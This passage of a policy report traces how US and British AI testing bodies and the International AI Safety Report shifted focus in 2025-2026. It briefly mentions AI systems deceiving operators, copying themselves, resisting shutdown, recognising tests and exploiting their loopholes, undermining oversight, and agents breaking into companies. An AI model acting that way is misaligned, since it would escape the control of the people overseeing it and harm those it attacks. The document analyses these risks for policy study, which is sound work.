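The centre also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration dropped its choice, a former Anthropic researcher named Burns, within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) corrected an earlier claim that Burns would leave the centre altogether, whereas ABC News describes him as "hired and then fired". By May the director was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science (Johnson). Fall's experience suited a scientific agency, but he resigned within a few months. By November the head of NIST was filling in.

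Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think the centre might gain influence and money by being closer to the president. Britain moved its institute to the Cabinet Office in July, so both governments have brought their testers nearer to the people who promote AI. The British move was at least formal and public, which makes it easier for legislators to ask who is responsible.

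The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget, according to ABC News. This implies a British budget of roughly $80 million a year. The £360 million that The Indian Express reported for Britain is not an annual figure, so it is not directly comparable with the centre's $10 million. The United States develops most of the leading models but spends far less than Britain on its main civilian testing body, although the NSA and the national laboratories do related work from their own budgets.

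In June 2026 the House science committee advanced Jay Obernolte's bill to establish the centre in law and authorise funding for it (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. OpenAI had also called for a stronger centre. Its support is some evidence against the view that government testing holds companies back, though a large developer may have its own reasons to prefer a federal tester it already knows.

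### The return of frontier risk

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It requires the Treasury secretary and the directors of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified method for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber-attacks. A model above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to such a model before they release it to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes this as part of a wider effort to strengthen the country's cyber defences.

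The order put risk back on the White House's agenda sixteen months after Vance said he would not talk about safety, but it gave the lead to security agencies rather than the centre. People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that some officials believed the order assigned work the centre already did to a new group.

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director help to set the standard and then decide which models meet it. Under that arrangement, no outsider could catch a mistake. Liu recommends bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, whose staff already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. She also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Secrecy has one technical advantage,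 since developers cannot train a model to do well on questions they have never seen. Liu's proposal would preserve that advantage, because the research centres could check a classified test without publishing it.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a White House official who said the administration finished a framework for these tests by its deadline. The framework covers only hacking, and companies can decline to take part.

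In late September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised to monitor their models, commission outside assessments and set up independent board committees to receive the results. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) lists cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unauthorised access as the areas that need safeguards. By early November, the administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies kept their promises.

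Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that the force has 120 days to make recommendations on subjects including cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how companies report breaches. That deadline falls in early 2027. The president has also commissioned a report on AI's risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which could be the broadest American assessment since the change of name. The White House's brief description does not specify which risks it will cover.

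### Where loss of control fits in

None of the centre's five public evaluations tests whether a model deceives its operators, copies itself or resists being shut down. Hijacking tests come close, but they measure only whether an attacker can take over an agent. A model that resisted every attack could still escape everyone's control and pursue an aim that nobody gave it.

The executive order and the August framework leave a similar gap. A hacking test shows what a model can do when told to attack a network, but not whether it would attack one without being told. This difference became important in the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into real companies weeks before officials finished the framework. Officials could have learned from a high hacking score that such a break-in was possible, but not that it was likely.

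The accord comes closest to covering loss of control, but it commits companies, not the government, to monitoring their models' alignment with people's intentions during training and use. The October practices on agents that undermine oversight are also advice to developers. Some of the centre's unpublished evaluations may deal with loss of control, since the words "demonstrable risks" in its mandate permit such tests, but the government has not told the public of any.

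The official vocabulary may make the subject harder to discuss. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses people at almost everything, and many warnings about loss of control concern such a system. Federal agencies now have to use "Super Intelligence" for all AI, so an agency that wants to study the hypothetical kind will need another word for it. Tom's Hardware expects some confusion (*Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

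### Subjects without a visible federal tester

No federal body appears to be testing frontier models for discrimination. Such testing is missing from the centre's public evaluations, the taskforce's listed subjects, the executive order and the accord. The NIST consortium's group on "bias effects" is only a partial exception, because its work is meant for intelligence analysts rather than the public.

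The same seems to be true of content provenance, or tracing where a picture, recording or text came from and whether AI made it. Biden's officials had worked on this, but the 2026 initiatives do not mention it. The centre also seems to have no public counterpart to the British studies of persuasion and emotional dependence. Employment is different, because the Action Plan assigned that work to the Labor Department and the government's statisticians.

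NIST's newest programme, the AI Technology Evaluation announced in July 2026, could fill some of these gaps. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as providing exclusive data for grading models' performance in selected areas. NIST calls it a "sequestered testbed" because developers cannot see the test data in advance. Such data would suit a test for bias, since a developer could not tune a model to pass it. But the stated aim is to measure performance, and NIST would have to compare results between groups of people because a model can score well on average while serving one group badly.

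Officials may also have studied subjects on which they have published nothing. In 2025, for example, NIST left a report on an earlier red-teaming exercise unpublished. Without a published study, regulators, employers and the people affected have nothing to use. The centre could repeat the British career-advice test at little cost, but its mandate limits its evaluations to threats to national security.

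## What the international report covered in 2025 and in 2026

Each government decides what its own institute tests, but many of them also support a shared assessment, the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues published the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, shortly before the next summit, in Delhi. Britain and the United States renamed their institutes in between, so comparing the two editions can show whether the shift went beyond national bodies. The second edition covers fewer risks. It has no section on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment or market concentration, but still has one on loss of control.

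### Thirteen risks, then eight

Both editions cover general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) divided the risks into 13 sections, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divided them into eight. The table gives each section's length in pages, calculated from the tables of contents.

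| Risk | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake content | 5 | 5 | Kept, and widened to criminal activity |
| Manipulation | 5 | 7 | Kept, and widened beyond public opinion |
| Cyber-attacks | 7 | 7 | Kept |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 9 | 7 | Kept |
| Unreliable systems | 4 | 5 | Kept |
| Bias | 8 | None | Dropped |
| Loss of control | 10 | 8 | Kept |
| Labour market | 9 | 5 | Kept |
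| Gap between countries in AI research | 4 | None | Dropped |
| Market concentration | 5 | None | Dropped |
| Environment | 11 | None | Dropped |
| Privacy | 5 | None | Dropped |
| Copyright | 5 | None | Dropped |
| Human autonomy | None | 7 | Added |

The six dropped sections had filled 38 of the 87 pages on these risks. Malicious use takes up 26 pages in both editions, but its share rose from 30 to 51 per cent because the rest shrank. Systemic risks, which come from the widespread use of AI rather than from one attack or fault, fell from 45 to 24 per cent. Coverage of loss of control shrank by two pages, but its share grew from 11 to 16 per cent. Page counts are a crude measure, since an editor can shorten a section without changing its findings.

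The second edition may cover subjects that have no section of their own. For example, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword that it reviews the "concentration of power", although no section has that title. The discussion of open-weight models moved from the chapter on risks in the first edition to the chapter on managing risks in the second.

### The subjects that stayed

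The evidence on cyber-attacks and weapons became more worrying. In 2025, Bengio reported that AI could handle cyber tasks of low and medium complexity. A year later, Bengio and colleagues described a competition in which an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and state-linked attackers were by then using AI in their operations, though it was still uncertain whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. On biological weapons, the first edition noted that one company had raised its risk rating for its best model from "low" to "medium". The second reported that several developers had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

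Both editions of the report judge that current systems lack the abilities needed for loss of control. The first edition's summary defined the danger in terms of "hypothetical future scenarios", but the second edition's summary leaves out "hypothetical" and "future". The second edition also reports that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. It gives loss of control more weight relative to other risks than the first edition did, although the Paris statement does not mention the risk and the American centre has published no test for it.

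The section on manipulation also grew. The first edition covered the manipulation of public opinion, and the second covered influence on people's beliefs more generally. In experiments, AI-written content could change beliefs as effectively as content written by people. The second edition cited evidence that AI had been used for manipulation outside experiments, but described this use as not widespread.

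The labour section of the 2025 report mainly discussed how many jobs AI might automate and how fast people were adopting it. The 2026 section was shorter but included early evidence of AI's effects. Overall employment had not changed, but demand for early-career workers seemed to be falling in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

Human autonomy is the only new section. It covers the weakening of critical thinking, "automation bias" (the habit of trusting a system's answers without checking them properly), and companion chatbots, which have tens of millions of users. A small share of these users show increasing loneliness and spend less time with other people. The British institute was studying much the same problem, which it called emotional dependence.

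### The subjects that went

The 2025 report's section on bias was longer than its section on cyber-attacks. Bengio listed bias among the harms that were "already well established" and reported that AI systems frequently show biases about race, gender, age, disability and political opinion. Researchers were still studying the subject and had recently found subtler forms of discrimination.

The longest section was on the environment. It described a rapid rise in the use of energy, water and raw materials, with no clear sign of slowing. The Paris summit had made AI's energy use one of its main subjects, but within a year the international report no longer had a section on it.

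The first edition connected copyright to safety. Because the law on training data is unsettled, companies reveal less about the data they use, which makes it harder for outsiders to study their models. Market concentration can also be dangerous. If many banks and hospitals rely on the same few models, a fault in one model could disrupt all these institutions at once.

Privacy is the least settled of the dropped subjects. A model can leak sensitive information from its training data, and a malicious user can use it to infer facts about a particular person. Researchers had not found widespread privacy violations by early 2025, but companies were starting to use AI in healthcare and workplace monitoring, which created new risks.

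### The authors' reasons

The second edition acknowledges that its scope is narrower. A footnote names bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of subjects that the 2025 edition covered. Bengio wrote in his foreword that, "following extensive consultation", the authors had decided to focus on emerging risks, those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. Bengio and colleagues reasoned that a careful review helps policymakers most where the science is least certain, and that a narrower report would complement other work, including that of a new United Nations scientific panel.

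The argument from uncertainty is sensible, because experts have limited time and regulators already have laws and a large literature on discrimination. But the 2026 report did not apply it consistently. The 2025 report listed scams, intimate images made without consent, biased outputs and privacy violations together as established harms. The 2026 report kept the first two and dropped the others, even though it described the evidence on harm from AI-generated media as "robust". The amount of evidence therefore cannot explain the choice.

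The focus on frontier AI explains the change in scope a little better. More capable image and voice generators make fraud more convincing, while much of the damage from bias has come from older and simpler systems. Yet frontier models can discriminate too, as the British institute's test of career advice had shown. The report also cited the Bletchley Declaration, which emphasised safety risks at the frontier. But the first edition came out of the same summit and covered bias, so the original mandate does not explain the change.

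The UN panel could not immediately cover the dropped subjects. According to the UN, the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the month the second edition appeared. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* says that the panel's first report informed a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva that summer. The panel's remit includes the opportunities and impacts of AI as well as the risks, so it can cover the dropped subjects, but it also has many others to address.

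### Who runs the report

Britain commissioned the report after the Bletchley summit and still does much of the administrative work. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says Britain will provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a permanent international home. The first edition lists eight secretariat members from the British institute and two from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and the second lists nine from the British institute and five from Mila. Britain therefore pays for at least its own staff. The Crown owns the copyright in both editions.

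The procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) give the chair the final decision on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. British officials have no formal control over the text. Each participating country nominates one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. Members who still disagree with the near-final version can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

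The secretariat still has much contact with the writers. It advises the chair on whom to recruit, collects the panel's comments and helps to make the report suitable for policymakers. Neither companies nor governments could overrule the scientists who wrote the first edition, but the UK government goes too far in claiming that "there was no industry or government influence" over its content. The same page says that the writers considered all feedback and used it where needed, and the reviewers included companies and government nominees.

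Under the 2024 procedures, reports were also supposed to be comprehensive about the risks of the AI systems they covered. The second edition covers general-purpose AI but leaves out several of its known risks, which is hard to reconcile with that principle. However, the procedures were written for the first report, and officials were due to review them before any later one.

### The missing American

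The US government took part in the first edition, with Saif M. Khan of the Commerce Department as its nominee. Writing finished on 5 December 2024, while Joe Biden was still president. The Trump administration initially stayed involved. On 4 July 2025, almost five months after Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, the panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice still included Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Commerce Department.

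The second edition's panel has no American nominee. The other 29 countries on the first panel are still represented, as are the European Union, the UN and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) refers to nominees from "more than 30 countries and international organisations", which is correct but could easily be misread as more than 30 countries. The summary by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) gives the number of countries as 29.

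Bengio said that American officials commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department did not explain why. It may have objected to something in the text, or the decision may have been part of a wider withdrawal from international bodies, since the United States had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January 2026. The panel gives only technical advice and its members do not endorse any policy, so staying on it would have committed the administration to little.

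Many Americans still worked on the report. Its writers include researchers from Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the second edition. OpenAI was not among the company reviewers of the first.

### Did politics narrow the report?

There is some reason to suspect political influence. Two advisers to the chair worked on planning the second edition from February to July 2025, and Kyle excluded bias from the British institute's work that February. The research agenda that the institute published after it changed its name also resembles the second edition's table of contents. Both cover cyber-attacks, dangerous biology and chemistry, crime, human influence, autonomous systems and societal resilience, and neither has a section on bias. The US administration also objected to government work on diversity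 and climate change, and Britain would have had a reason to keep the Americans on the panel.

A report written to please Washington would probably have looked different. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its risk framework, yet the report expanded its section on manipulation. It also kept loss of control, which was not among Lutnick's examples of demonstrable risks. Nobody has produced evidence that an official asked for the report's coverage of bias to be removed, and the United States left the panel anyway.

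The similarity to the British agenda also has an innocent explanation. The institute's researchers and the report's writers read the same studies and know many of the same people. Kobi Hackenburg, who led much of the institute's research on persuasion, was one of the report's informal reviewers.

Bengio's own priorities may have mattered more than any government's. He had complained after the Paris summit that leaders were not taking the gravest risks seriously enough, and a report on frontier AI has more room for those risks. The narrower scope also suited the British government, which had little reason to oppose it. Washington may have pressed for the change, but there is stronger evidence that Bengio and his colleagues decided on it themselves.

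### What the two updates reveal about the timing

Bengio and his colleagues also published two short updates between the editions, because they thought AI was changing too fast for an annual report. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published in October, covered new capabilities and what they meant for biological risks, cybersecurity, jobs and human oversight. Its highlights do not mention discrimination, privacy or the environment. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published a month later, covered technical safeguards and how companies and governments manage risk.

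The updates' subjects fit the narrower scope of 2026, but they were chosen because those areas had changed most since January, so they do not prove that a decision to drop the rest had already been made. In July 2025, the notice about the panel in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) still said only that the second publication would "build on the content of the first". The scope probably narrowed during 2025, after the British institute changed its name, but no public document gives a date for the decision.

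Both updates describe a panel with representatives of 30 countries, which is the number including the United States. Unless that description was out of date, the United States left the panel between the end of November 2025 and the beginning of February 2026.

### The network of institutes drops "safety"

The national testing bodies changed the name of their international network at about the same time. Ten members had launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that aim "to advance AI safety", help people understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to minimise harm.

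In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British institute announced the change and became the network's coordinator, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

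This official explanation leaves out an earlier argument among the members. Rachovitsa reported that Britain and the United States had already proposed a new name, which the others rejected, so these two governments are the most likely source of the idea to rename the network. The adopted name contains neither Britain's "security" nor America's "innovation", so it may have been a compromise.

"Measurement" describes a method rather than a subject. The members can use it to study bias, cyber-attacks or loss of control, but the new name does not commit them to studying any of these. In the old mission statement, they at least promised to work on risks and ways to reduce harm.

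The members also began to describe the purpose of their work differently. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says that countries need shared ways to understand AI to "build trust and support confident adoption". The network later met in Seoul and published a document on best practice in evaluation. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, which describes that meeting, also links evaluation to trust and adoption. Kyle had made the same argument in Munich. But if the network tests AI mainly to encourage adoption, its members may find it awkward to publish results that make people less willing to use it.

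Both governments had wanted a new name, but within the network Britain helped lead the two joint tests that the United States missed.

Australia, by contrast, founded an institute with "safety" in its name. In May 2026 it made an agreement with Britain, so the difference in vocabulary did not stop the two countries from working together. Australia's choice also shows that allies of the United States were not generally obliged to drop the word.

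### From Paris to Delhi

India hosted the next summit in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. "Impact" is even further from "safety" than "action" was, since an impact can be good or bad. However, the organisers were more welcoming to the scientific report than those in Paris, where it had received a cool reception. The British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, wrote in his foreword that the report would be showcased in Delhi.

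The official language changed between the ministers' forewords to the two editions. Kyle and his French counterpart, Clara Chappaz, wrote in their joint foreword to the first edition that "safety brings trust!" Less than three weeks after that edition came out, Kyle removed "safety" from his institute's name. A year later, Narayan wrote about security, opportunity and growth, and did not use the words "safety" or "risk" except in the report's title.

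Vaishnaw, writing for the host country, used both words. He closely tied safety in India and other developing countries to inclusion, fair access to computing power and the readiness of institutions. This continued the French concern with countries that earlier discussions had left out. But he also recommended model evaluations, the thresholds for dangerous capabilities that ministers had promised in Seoul, and "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises particular precautions if its model reaches a certain level. His foreword was not binding, but he was more specific about safety than the leaders in Paris had been, even though India's summit was about "impact".
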